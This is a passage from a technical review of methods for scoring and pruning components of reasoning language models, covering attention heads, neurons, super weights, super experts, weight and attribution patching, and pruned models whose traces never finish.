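| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.00065 | 1.65 | 97% | 27.6 (18.8 to 37.3) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.00020 | 1.54 | 26% | 32.2 (26.4 to 38.6) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.00009 | 1.46 | 99.6% | −1.1 (−18.6 to 21.2) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.00362 | 1.25 | 60% | 20.5 (−7.4 to 38.4) |

A loss of 0.00065 means the model gives the answer a probability of about 99.94%. Removing almost any head leaves that probability close to 100%, so most heads score close to zero and their order is largely arbitrary.

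Pruning by answer scores did worse than pruning by trace scores in all five repetitions for both 1.5-billion-weight models. Pruning by trace scores left them with roughly 31% and 37% accuracy, which was 27.6 and 32.2 points higher than pruning by answer scores, so the models pruned by answer scores solved almost nothing. The results for the larger models are inconclusive. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the advantage of trace scores was −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8 points in the three repetitions.

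The near-zero loss that Mishra blames cannot be the whole explanation. When the trace is deleted, the loss on the answer is well above zero, so the scores have something to measure. Yet pruning by the resulting scores was just as harmful. Compared with pruning by trace scores, the smaller distilled model did 27.6 points worse and the smaller conventional one 35.9 points worse. A simpler explanation is that a pruned model has to write the whole trace itself, and only the trace scores measure how well it can do that.

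Pruning by trace scores protects, among other things, a model's ability to write a usable solution. The models pruned by answer scores gave an answer in a recognisable format only 56 to 64% of the time, compared with more than 97% for those pruned by trace scores. Trace scores also contain information that weight size does not. With the 40 heads with the smallest weights removed, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 1.2% of the problems.

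The problem does not affect Causal Attribution Pruning or Reasoning-Aware Compression, because neither scores an answer that follows the model's own trace.

### How perplexity can hide the damage

Mishra recommends judging pruned reasoning models by accuracy instead of perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token when given the correct preceding text, so a mistake at one token doesn't affect later predictions. It also averages over many easy tokens.

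Suppose a 200-token solution contains five numbers that the model has to calculate, and pruning raises the loss on each of them from 0.1 to 1. The average loss rises by 5 × 0.9 / 200 = 0.0225, which raises perplexity by about 2%. But the probability of getting all five numbers right falls from 61% to 0.7%.

The audit's own evidence for this is mixed. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, pruning by answer scores gave a slightly lower loss on reasoning traces than pruning by trace scores, but average accuracy was 20.5 points lower, a gap that could be due to chance. In R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where the accuracy gap is well established, the loss was 3.18 higher with answer scores, or 24 times the perplexity, which is large enough to make the damage obvious from the loss alone.

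### One head with nearly all the importance

In both distilled models, a single head held almost all the importance measured on the final answer. This head was in the same position in both models and also ranked first on the trace. Before the test, Mishra registered a prediction that more concentrated answer scores would lead to larger losses, because when one head holds nearly all the importance, pruning by those scores would protect that head and remove the others almost at random.

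The results did not support the prediction. The rank correlation between concentration and accuracy loss was −0.80, the opposite of the expected direction, but it is based on four models, two of which have very uncertain losses. The two most concentrated models are the distilled ones, one of each size, so concentration coincides with distillation rather than size. Mishra calls the question unresolved, partly on the mistaken grounds that these two models are the largest.

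The two smaller models allow a better comparison. The top head's share was 26% in the conventional model and 97% in the distilled one, yet the conventional model lost slightly more accuracy. Distillation may have affected the losses in other ways, but this comparison doesn't support the prediction either.

A preliminary experiment removed only the dominant head. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.4% to 2.6% in the smaller distilled model and from 68.8% to 1.4% in the larger one. In the smaller model, removing any of three randomly chosen early-layer heads changed accuracy by less than 5 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from these results about whether the dominant head is a reasoning head. Three random heads are too few for comparison, and in the larger model removing one of them lowered accuracy by 45.4 points. The test also did not show whether the model had stopped reasoning correctly or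 could no longer produce a readable answer. A proper test would compare the dominant head with 10 to 20 random heads from each part of the network and report how many answers were readable.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why removing random heads is a necessary control. In Qwen3 models, removing heads with an identified role in logic problems reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of other heads. In a Mistral model, removing either group did severe damage, so the large drop after removing the identified heads was weak evidence of their role.

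### The smallest unit that can be scored

Mishra also scored neurons in the MLP blocks of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which have 8,960 neurons each. Removing one neuron typically changed the loss on the trace by 0.000024. The measurement floor, estimated from a disturbance about the size of a rounding error, was 0.0001, so most single-neuron effects were too small to detect.

Mishra split the calibration data in half, ranked groups of neurons on each half, and compared the rankings to find the smallest group with a repeatable score.

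| Neurons per group | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

Above 100 neurons, the correlation stayed over 0.8.

Adding up the scores of single neurons does not reliably predict the effect of removing them together. For 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra compared the change in loss from removing the whole group with the sum of the changes from removing each neuron separately. Removing the group raised the loss in 45 cases, but the sum was negative in all 50, so the two had opposite signs in 90% of the groups.

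Mishra attributes this to cancellation between neurons. To see how the signs can differ, suppose two neurons each contribute 1 to an output whose ideal value is 1.2, and the loss is the squared error.

| Neurons removed | Output | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.64 | |
| Either one | 1 | 0.04 | −0.60 |
| Both | 0 | 1.44 | +0.80 |

Removing both neurons raises the loss because the output requires at least one of them, even though each looks harmful on its own and their separate effects add up to −1.20.

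A small systematic error in the measurements could produce the same pattern. If every single-neuron measurement were too low by 0.00002, a sum of 100 would be too low by 0.002, while the measurement for the whole group would be too low by only 0.00002. All 50 sums were negative, which makes a shared error plausible. Either way, engineers cannot get a group's importance by adding up these scores.

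Scores that are unreliable for single neurons can still be useful for choosing large sets of them. Removing the top-ranked 1% of neurons (about 2,500) raised the loss on the trace by 0.70, at least eight times as much as removing random neurons did. Errors in individual scores matter less when an engineer selects thousands of neurons at once, which may also be why Task-Circuit Quantization works despite scoring every weight separately.

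Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found that removing far fewer than a hundred neurons can make a model collapse. They added random noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and removed them in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In the four models that Mishra audited, this took between 3 and 23 neurons.

Scoring these neurons one at a time would miss their importance as a set. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose set has four neurons, perplexity was 17.9 with all of them in place. Removing any one raised it to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but removing all four raised it to almost 1.6 million.

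### Subtracting general importance

A part may score highly on reasoning traces just because it matters for all text. Mishra tried to correct for this by subtracting each part's importance on comparable text without reasoning. If some parts are specific to reasoning, the corrected ranking should differ clearly from the uncorrected one.

For heads, the corrected and uncorrected rankings disagreed about as much as two corrected rankings from different halves of the data. The ratios of the two disagreements were 1.00, 1.08 and 0.97 at the top 5%, 10% and 20%. The corrected ranking may add nothing to the uncorrected one, or it may be too noisy for a useful comparison.

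A stricter control used the model's own traces with their tokens shuffled, which keeps the vocabulary and length but destroys the argument. With this control, the rank correlation between corrected and uncorrected importance was 0.51. The overlap among top heads was 0.71 to 0.79, above the 0.7 limit set in advance for calling the two sets separate. Although the result narrowly failed that test, a correlation of 0.51 still allows the two rankings to differ considerably.

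For neurons, Mishra compared the damage from removing the top of each ranking:

| Share of neurons removed | Rise in loss, top reasoning-specific neurons | Rise in loss, top neurons without correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

Removing random neurons raised the loss by only 0.007 to 0.085. Mishra concludes that engineers should protect the neurons with the highest uncorrected scores. This is reasonable advice for pruning, but the test provides little evidence about whether reasoning-specific neurons exist. The uncorrected ranking selects neurons for their effect on the trace, so removing its top neurons should raise the loss on the trace most whether or not such neurons exist. Measuring the loss on ordinary text would be more informative. The label "reasoning-specific" would be justified if removing the neurons given that label left the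 loss on ordinary text almost unchanged.

### Super weights and super experts

Some parts of a model have general importance, because removing them ruins almost all of the model's output. The smallest known example is the super weight, a single number that Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. In Llama-7B, it is one entry in the third layer's down projection. Setting it to zero lowered average accuracy on seven ordinary language tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

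The super weight multiplies an already large value from the gate and up projections, creating an enormous activation that stays in the residual stream for the rest of the network. Without the super weight, the model shifts probability towards common function words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. After the super weight was removed, the top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring only the enormous activation recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the activation explains only part of the super weight's role.

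In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) confirmed the collapse in five models using the locations published by Yu and colleagues. In five other models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from the audit, they removed the two largest weights and saw no effect. This shows that a weight's size is a poor way to identify super weights, but these models may still have some. Yu and colleagues locate super weights by looking for spikes in activations, and Qin and colleagues found 11 critical neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

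A weight can also be indispensable but a poor choice for training a new ability. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 supposed super weights in OLMo-1B, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell from 60.7% to 26.3%, about chance. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the down projections raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran this control only once.

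Their results complicate the advice to use accuracy instead of perplexity. Removing two super weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but its accuracy on the same multiple-choice questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The test only compares the probabilities the model assigns to four fixed answers, so a model that can no longer write may still do well on it. Accuracy is a better guide to reasoning when the model has to write out its solution.

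Super experts are a larger version of the same phenomenon. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large MLP block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for experts that produce enormous activations early enough to spread through the network. They found 3 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 10 of the more than 15,000 in the full R1 that do this. The table shows the effect of removing them, with Qwen3 in its reasoning mode.

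| Test | R1, intact | R1, without super experts | Qwen3, intact | Qwen3, without super experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.6 | 4.0 | 88.0 | 1.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.3 | 0 | 80.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.3 | 0 | 73.3 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 5.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| Perplexity | 3.33 | 5.18 | 8.70 | 59.86 |

Removing the same number of random experts from the same layers changed none of the accuracy scores by more than a point. This control is less fair for R1, because five of its super experts are shared experts, which process every token, while a random draw would mostly select experts that process few tokens. Qwen3 has no shared experts, so its comparison avoids this problem.

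R1 also shows more convincingly than any model in the audit that perplexity can mislead. Its perplexity rose by 56% while it lost nearly all its accuracy. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an older and smaller model, removing the super experts raised perplexity by 70%, but average accuracy on ordinary tests fell only from 60.3% to 43.9%.

Reasoning training did not create the super experts, because the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B has them in the same positions. The same experts also stand out on Wikipedia text, Chinese exam questions and computer code. A researcher who tested only mathematics would probably rank them as the most important reasoning experts in the network, although without them the models repeated themselves on nearly every MATH-500 problem until they reached the length limit.

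Su and colleagues trace the collapse to attention sinks. The softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to one, so many heads put most of their attention on the first token when they have little to add. The super experts' enormous activations draw this attention to the first token. Without those experts, the sink loses about 90% of its attention, and the heads mix in information from other tokens. Some newer models may be less vulnerable. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS has a trainable bias that absorbs surplus attention, and the developers of LongCat-Flash suppressed sinks during training.

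Removing critical neurons from reasoning models has similarly broad effects. After Qin and colleagues removed three neurons from R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the model scored zero on all seven tests they used, including mathematics, coding and short factual questions.

### Evidence that mathematics can be separated

Other important parts may be specific to one kind of task. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Math Neurosurgery* that weights specific to mathematics can be isolated. Their method scores every weight with Wanda's formula, once on mathematics problems and once on reading comprehension or general knowledge questions. It selects the weights that rank near the top for mathematics but not for the other questions.

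After the selected weights were removed, five models with 1 to 8 billion weights could no longer solve GSM8K problems, but their reading comprehension and general knowledge suffered about as little as when random weights were removed. Without the filter, removing the top weights for mathematics ruined the other abilities too. Multiplying the selected weights by a factor of 1.01 to 1.1 improved GSM8K scores by 4 to 17%, which suggests that these weights do more than keep the model functioning.

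But the removal experiment compares GSM8K, which requires a written solution, with multiple-choice tests, so a model that had lost its ability to write could produce the same pattern. OLMo-7B's results after losing its super weights show that this is plausible. A fairer comparison would include a long writing task without mathematics.

The choice of comparison text may explain much of the disagreement with Mishra. A shuffled mathematics trace still contains numbers and symbols, so subtracting its score removes importance for processing them, whereas subtracting reading comprehension scores does not. The weights that Christ and colleagues found may therefore be specific to mathematical text rather than to reasoning. They are also spread fairly evenly across the network's layers.

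*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example that is not affected by the difference between written and multiple-choice tests. Researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct how heat affects a rubber band, and separately removed two sets of neurons. The model reached the right physical conclusions in faulty grammar without its "language" neurons, and wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions without its "physical reasoning" neurons. General importance alone cannot explain these opposite errors. The example covers only one question, but the model is much larger than those in the audit, and separation might be easier to detect in larger models.

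### From heads and neurons to modules

The audit's best-supported results come from two models with 1.5 billion weights and one set of grade-school problems, and all four models belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Mishra limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, which probably cut off some of the distilled models' longer traces. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored only 71.2% before pruning, 20 points below the conventional model of the same size. Some of the accuracy lost after pruning may therefore come from solutions that became too long, as well as from ones that became wrong.

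Zhang and colleagues measured the loss on passages within the trace, so the problem with scoring final answers does not undermine their module scores. But they used only passages tagged with one of four behaviours. In the audit, head rankings based on the answer correlated at only 0.12 to 0.35 with those based on the trace, so module rankings might also change if researchers scored calculations instead of backtracking.

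The noise in single-neuron scores does not carry over directly to scores for whole modules either. The final layer's up projection in the Llama student feeds more than 14,000 neurons, far above the 100 needed for repeatable scores in the small Qwen model. Module scores should therefore be easier to repeat, but researchers would still need to check this by comparing two halves of the calibration data.

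The question of whether scores reflect general importance matters most for module scores, because Zhang and colleagues did not score text without reasoning for comparison. Shuffled traces could provide that comparison.

Super weights probably do not explain why the final layer's up projection ranks so highly, because Yu and colleagues found them in down projections, mostly in early layers. Large activations in the final layer are also poor evidence of importance. Su and colleagues found three experts with extreme activations in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and removing them raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71.

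## Swapping weights to test whether a module stores a behaviour

Copying a module's weights into a matching model can help to show whether the module stores a behaviour or only passes it on. Shao and Wu's transplants did this with whole types of module. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, do it with single attention heads and neurons. (They are a different group from the Sun and colleagues who proposed Wanda.)

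### Copying weights instead of activations

Suppose a model has two parts in a row. The first multiplies its input by a, and the second multiplies the result by b. The base model has a = 0 and b = 1. Training changes a to 1 and leaves b unchanged. For an input of 1, the base model outputs 0 and the trained model outputs 1.

| Copied from the trained model into the base model | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
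| First part's activation | 1 |
| Second part's activation | 1 |
| First part's weight | 1 |
| Second part's weight | 0 |

Copying activations makes both parts look responsible. Copying weights picks out only the first, where training made its change.

Sun and colleagues compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version on the same prompt, such as one that asks for an answer entirely in capital letters. Because whole answers are hard to compare, they measure an internal signal. They first run the tuned model on several hundred prompts with and without the instruction, and take the average difference in the residual stream at each layer as a vector v. They then add each layer's vector to the base model and keep the one that best makes it follow the instruction. In Llama-3.2-3B, this was the vector from layer 17 of 28.

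Let F be the similarity between v and a model's residual stream at that layer. The score of a component c is the share of the gap between the two models that its weights close:

E(c) = average of [ F(base with c's tuned weights) − F(base) ] / [ F(tuned) − F(base) ]

If F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.8 in the tuned model and 0.35 after the swap, the component's weight score is (0.35 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.25. The activation score uses the same formula but copies the component's activation instead of its weights. A component with a high weight score is a candidate source of the behaviour. If the activation score is high but the weight score is low, the component is probably a convergence point, where signals from earlier parts come together.

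Swapping a neuron means copying its column of the gate projection, its column of the up projection and its row of the down projection. Swapping a head means copying only its query and output weights, because heads in newer Llama models share key and value weights. Swapping a head could therefore miss a change that training made in a value projection.

A weight can also score low even when the behaviour depends on it. Suppose the output is the product of two weights, a and b, and training changed both from 0 to 1. Copying either weight alone would still give an output of 0, although the behaviour needs both. Swaps can also detect only differences between the two models. Ward and colleagues found that base Llama already represents backtracking, so swaps between it and its distilled counterpart might find the weights that trigger backtracking but not those that make it possible.

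### Sources in early neurons, convergence in middle heads

The localisation experiments cover six formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas or adding a title. None of them concerns reasoning. Sun and colleagues chose these because the vectors for other instructions were too weak to use. The main models were Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion weights.

For the capital-letters instruction, copying activations identified mostly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the middle heads sharply reduced the tuned model's ability to follow the instruction, but copying their tuned weights into the base model restored little of it. Removing the early neurons reduced this ability more, and copying their weights restored much more of it. The heads were necessary but could not create the signal themselves, as one would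 expect if they are where signals converge.

Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons feed the 20 highest-scoring heads. On average, between 34% and 37% of these neurons were among those that weight patching had identified, which is far above chance in models with hundreds of thousands of neurons. But both rankings multiply the same weight changes by a gradient, so neurons that training changed a lot would tend to appear in both.

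A test of specificity is more convincing. Copying the 2,000 early neurons found for one instruction usually restored that instruction better than the other five, a pattern that general fragility would not produce. The neurons also acted collectively, since no single neuron accounted for the behaviour but removing a fairly small set could make performance collapse.

A neuron's gate and up weights mattered more than its down weights. Ranking neurons by the gate or up weights alone recovered much of the full ranking, while ranking them by the down weights recovered far less. On average, instruction tuning had also changed MLP modules, especially the gate projections, more than attention modules. But in DeepSeek's distilled students the output projections usually changed most, so we can't reliably predict which modules one kind of training will change from those another kind changed.

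Sun and colleagues included mathematics only in an experiment on merging specialised models. They combined versions of Llama-2-13B trained for code, instructions and mathematics, and used component scores to decide how much each version contributed to each head and neuron. Their method had the best average in three of four combinations.

| Merged models | Method | GSM8K | MATH | Instruction following | Average of six tests |
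|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and mathematics | WIDEN, best earlier method | 66.0 | 14.6 | 30.8 | 36.7 |
| | Weight-patching scores | 64.1 | 14.0 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| All three | WIDEN, best earlier method | 64.2 | 13.5 | 31.4 | 37.0 |
| | Weight-patching scores | 62.9 | 13.1 | 42.1 | 37.8 |

The gain comes mainly from instruction following. In all four combinations, some other method did better on both mathematics tests, so the experiment gives little evidence that the scores identify the weights responsible for mathematical ability.

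### How much accuracy the gradient shortcut costs

Copying every neuron separately is slow, so Sun and colleagues also estimate the result. They multiply each weight's change during training by the gradient of F and add up the products for each component. Shao and Wu's distances could be combined with Zhang and colleagues' sensitivities in an estimate of the same form, so the accuracy of this method is relevant there too.

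| Model | Time for exact swaps of all neurons | Time for the estimate | Overlap of the top 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 hours | 6 seconds | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.6 days | 5 seconds | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B | 20 days | 28 seconds | 49% |

The estimate is useful for listing candidates, but in the two larger models about half of its top neurons are not in the exact top 1,000. For heads, the top 20 overlapped by 66 to 68% at all three sizes.

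*When Attribution Patching Lies* examines the same problem for activations. It finds that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, not from the curvature of the component itself, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. Across three model families, the curvature from the network's response was 2 to 66 times this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

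The proposed correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion for the whole network. Let M be the output being measured, δ the change in the component's activation, and H the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to that activation. The corrected estimate is

Δ = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The first term is ordinary attribution patching. The second requires one more backward pass, without ever writing out the full matrix H. A reliability score compares the two terms:

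R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

In the earlier example of removing a = 2 when the loss is a², R is 4/8 = 0.5. R counts as infinite when the gradient is zero. This flags the components that a first-order score wrongly treats as irrelevant.

For large changes, the remaining error can still be serious, because its upper bound grows with the cube of the step size. A multi-step version divides δ into K smaller steps and corrects each one, which lowers the bound by a factor of K². The table shows the average error on the five components (attention heads or others) with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

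| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Choosing the right name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M | Choosing the right name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Choosing the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Comparing numbers | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Recalling a fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

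The correction works well for choosing names and comparing numbers, but hardly helps with factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error because the step was too large. Zhang and colleagues' steps are also large, so a single correction might not be enough for their scores.

Estimation errors can change a ranking considerably. One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. The reliability score had flagged this head, with R = 1.32. In Pythia-410M, flagging everything with R above 0.3 identified 89% of the estimates that were more than 50% off, although only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

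The correction needs an extra backward pass for each component. That takes about as much computation as running the model once with the component's activation replaced, which gives the exact effect. For the 224 modules of an 8-billion-weight Llama, measuring the effect directly is probably better.

If most of the error arises downstream, estimates should be more accurate for the final layer than for early layers, because fewer non-linear steps follow it. A ranking of all modules would then compare estimates of unequal accuracy, and low scores in earlier layers would be less trustworthy. This doesn't explain why the final layer's up projection scored highest.

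### When the estimates point the wrong way

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested attribution patching on five two-layer transformers, each with about 104,000 weights, trained to match brackets. McCann replaced each of ten components with its average output and compared the change in loss with attribution patching's estimate. The estimates correlated negatively with the measured effects in three models (−0.22, −0.19 and −0.63) and positively in the other two (0.11 and 0.59).

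McCann attributes this to small, noisy gradients near a minimum of the loss, as in the earlier example of (a − 2)². However, with only ten components, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so it is safer to call these estimates uninformative than reversed. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, the correlation over six blocks was 0.05, and the estimates were 10 to 100 times too small.

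McCann recommends integrated gradients, which average the gradient over many points between the original activation and its replacement. With 32 points, the correlation was above 0.9995 in the tiny models and 0.98 in Pythia-70m. But this agreement holds by construction, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change. Computing 32 gradients for one component also takes far more work than removing the component and measuring the loss.

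### Choosing what a model can lose

Despite these errors, attribution can be much better than simpler scores. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) ranked the rows of all seven kinds of module in five models. A row is the set of weights that produces one number in a module's output, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million rows. The study set the lowest-ranked 30% of rows to zero and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

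| Model | Smallest weights | Smallest activations | Relevance propagation | Integrated gradients | Both attribution methods combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 364,252 | 93,828 | 288 | 603 | 149 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48,289 | 89,751 | 599 | 993 | 120 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.05 million | 139,874 | 830 | 98 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.38 million | 65,900 | 724 | 229 | 187 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 316,743 | 188 million | 514 | 135 | 141 |

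Relevance propagation passes credit for the output backwards through the network, layer by layer, using special rules for attention. Both this method and integrated gradients are clearly better at identifying dispensable rows than weight or activation size. Eswar and colleagues did not test one-step attribution patching, so their result does not support using it.

All these models are also badly damaged. Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of 16.5 when intact, so even 149 is very poor. Results were more encouraging in a milder test that removed 10% of rows from Llama-3.1-8B, chosen by integrated gradients or the combined ranking. Average accuracy on eight ordinary tests was about 58%, compared with 67% for the intact model. The simpler scores may do especially badly in this audit because it ranks rows from different modules against one another, and weight and activation sizes differ between modules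 for reasons unrelated to importance.

To test where the advantage comes from, Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B as an attribution method had, but chose the rows at random. With integrated gradients' row counts for each layer, random choice raised perplexity from 98 to 1,301, so the choice of rows mattered a great deal. With relevance propagation's counts, it lowered perplexity from 830 to 459. Relevance propagation apparently gave a good estimate of how much each layer could lose, but its choice of rows within the layers was worse than random.

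The audit also shows that a repeatable score can be inaccurate. Wanda's row rankings from 8 and 128 text samples had a correlation of 0.9998, yet removing the lowest-ranked rows raised perplexity to 360,083. Relevance propagation was less repeatable (0.91) but far more accurate. Comparing two halves of the calibration data, as Mishra did, can therefore reveal that a score is noisy, but it cannot show that a stable score measures importance.

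### Learning the scores

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) trains the importance scores directly. Each component's score starts at zero. At every training step, the method picks a random number k and softly selects the k components with the highest scores. The other components take values from a contrasting input. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the selected components better preserve the model's behaviour.

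The selection gives component i a mask value

αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c)

where sᵢ is its score, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the method chooses c so that all the mask values add up to k. With scores of 2 and 0 and k = 1, c is −1 and the mask values are 0.73 and 0.27. Because k varies, one ranking has to work for both small and large selections, each nested inside the next like Russian dolls.

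The first training step amounts to a gradient estimate. Later steps adjust each component's score while many other components are also masked, so the scores can reflect how components depend on or substitute for one another.

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark keeps a method's top-ranked components, replaces the rest, and measures how strongly the model still prefers the right answer. It then averages the results over selections of different sizes. A method whose selections matched the intact model at every size would score 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components often exaggerate the preference, probably because the selection leaves out components that work against the answer. On a second measure, which rewards small selections that still give the right answer, the method's lead over integrated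 gradients was much less consistent. The poorer gradient methods mostly agreed with the learned ranking on attention heads but disagreed on MLP blocks, which matters here because Zhang and colleagues' top-ranked module belongs to an MLP.

To score weights, Arora and colleagues blend two versions of a model:

θ = θ₁ + α ⊙ (θ₂ − θ₁)

A weight with α = 0 keeps its value from the first version, and one with α = 1 takes its value from the second. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, returning 1% of the weights to their base values removed one behaviour that instruction tuning had added and largely preserved other abilities. Selecting the 1% by gradient preserved those abilities less well. The weight experiments did not cover reasoning training, but the method can learn from a reward instead of a loss, so researchers could apply it to a base model and a distilled student and reward correct solutions.

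### A proposed swap between a model and its quantized copy

The same approach could test Zhang and colleagues' claim that quantization especially harms the final layer and the gate projections. The proposed design uses R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its 3-bit AWQ version, which lost enough accuracy for the effects of swaps to be measurable.

Researchers would first convert each quantized module back to 16-bit numbers and undo AWQ's channel scaling, so that a swapped module receives inputs on the right scale. They would then run both models on the same traces, written by the original model, and measure the loss L separately on backtracking passages, calculated numbers and plain narrative text.

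For each of the 224 modules, they would make two swaps. The first puts the original module into the quantized model:

repair = [ L(quantized) − L(quantized with original module) ] / [ L(quantized) − L(original) ]

The second puts the quantized module into the original model:

harm = [ L(original with quantized module) − L(original) ] / [ L(quantized) − L(original) ]

Suppose the loss is 0.50 in the original model and 0.70 in the quantized one. If restoring a module lowers the quantized model's loss to 0.66, its repair is 20%. If quantizing only that module raises the original's loss to 0.52, its harm is 10%. The module's rounding error would then matter more when the rest of the model is also damaged. Measuring repair and harm across the model's modules takes 448 runs over fixed text, without generating new traces or computing gradients.

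A third run for each module would keep the quantized weights but replace the module's output with the original model's. Comparing the result with the repair score would separate damage that begins in a module from damage that passes through it.

| Copying the original weights | Copying the original output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large repair | Large repair | Rounding this module caused much of the damage |
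| Little repair | Large repair | The damage began earlier and passes through here |
| Little repair | Little repair | This module contributes little to the damage |

The final layer's up projection could easily fall in the second row, since it receives the accumulated errors of 31 earlier layers.

The swaps would show which modules rounding damages, but not which ones store reasoning. A module that stores backtracking but is undamaged by rounding would have a repair score near zero. To look for stored reasoning, researchers would have to make the same swaps between Llama-3.1-8B and the distilled student, then measure how often each hybrid backtracks and how many problems it solves.

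Finally, researchers should check the largest repair scores with accuracy tests. They could separately restore the final layer's MLP, the MLP with the highest repair score and each of three randomly chosen MLPs, then test each resulting model on the 500 problems of MATH-500. They could also restore the 15 gate projections in layers 9 to 23 together and compare them with 15 from other layers. The standard error of a difference between two models on 500 problems is about 3 points, so researchers would need several runs of each model to detect gains of around 5 points. If Zhang and colleagues are right, restoring the final layer's MLP and the middle gate projections should recover more accuracy than restoring equally large parts elsewhere, and should reduce the loss on reasoning passages by a larger share than the loss on narrative text.

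## Pruned models that reach the answer but do not stop

Researchers usually check an importance score by damaging or restoring part of a model and counting correct answers. They treat a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the part matters for reasoning. But a trace that never ends also counts as a failure, even if it contains the right answer. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Lan and colleagues (2026) separated endless traces from wrong answers in pruned reasoning models, and found that the endless traces accounted for much of the lost accuracy.

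They studied the R1 students with 1.5, 7, 8 and 14 billion weights and two OpenThinker3 models, which are open reasoning models also trained on written traces. They pruned each model in one step without retraining, mainly with SparseGPT calibrated on reasoning traces. They tested the models on 262 of the harder MATH-500 problems, the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and 95 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Each attempt could use up to 16,384 tokens and counted as correct only if the model ended its reasoning and gave a final answer.

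### Wrong answers and missing answers

Nguyen and colleagues took the problems that each unpruned model had solved and sorted the pruned model's attempts into three groups. The table shows the percentages for the 7-billion-weight Qwen student.

| Test | Sparsity | Correct | Finished but wrong | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 10% | 93 | 5 | 1 |
| | 50% | 92 | 4 | 4 |
| | 60% | 78 | 5 | 17 |
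| | 70% | 26 | 7 | 67 |
| AIME 2025 | 10% | 71 | 21 | 9 |
| | 50% | 64 | 18 | 18 |
| | 60% | 44 | 28 | 28 |
| | 70% | 13 | 14 | 73 |
| LiveCodeBench | 10% | 89 | 9 | 2 |
| | 50% | 65 | 24 | 11 |
| | 60% | 25 | 27 | 48 |
| | 70% | 0 | 0 | 100 |

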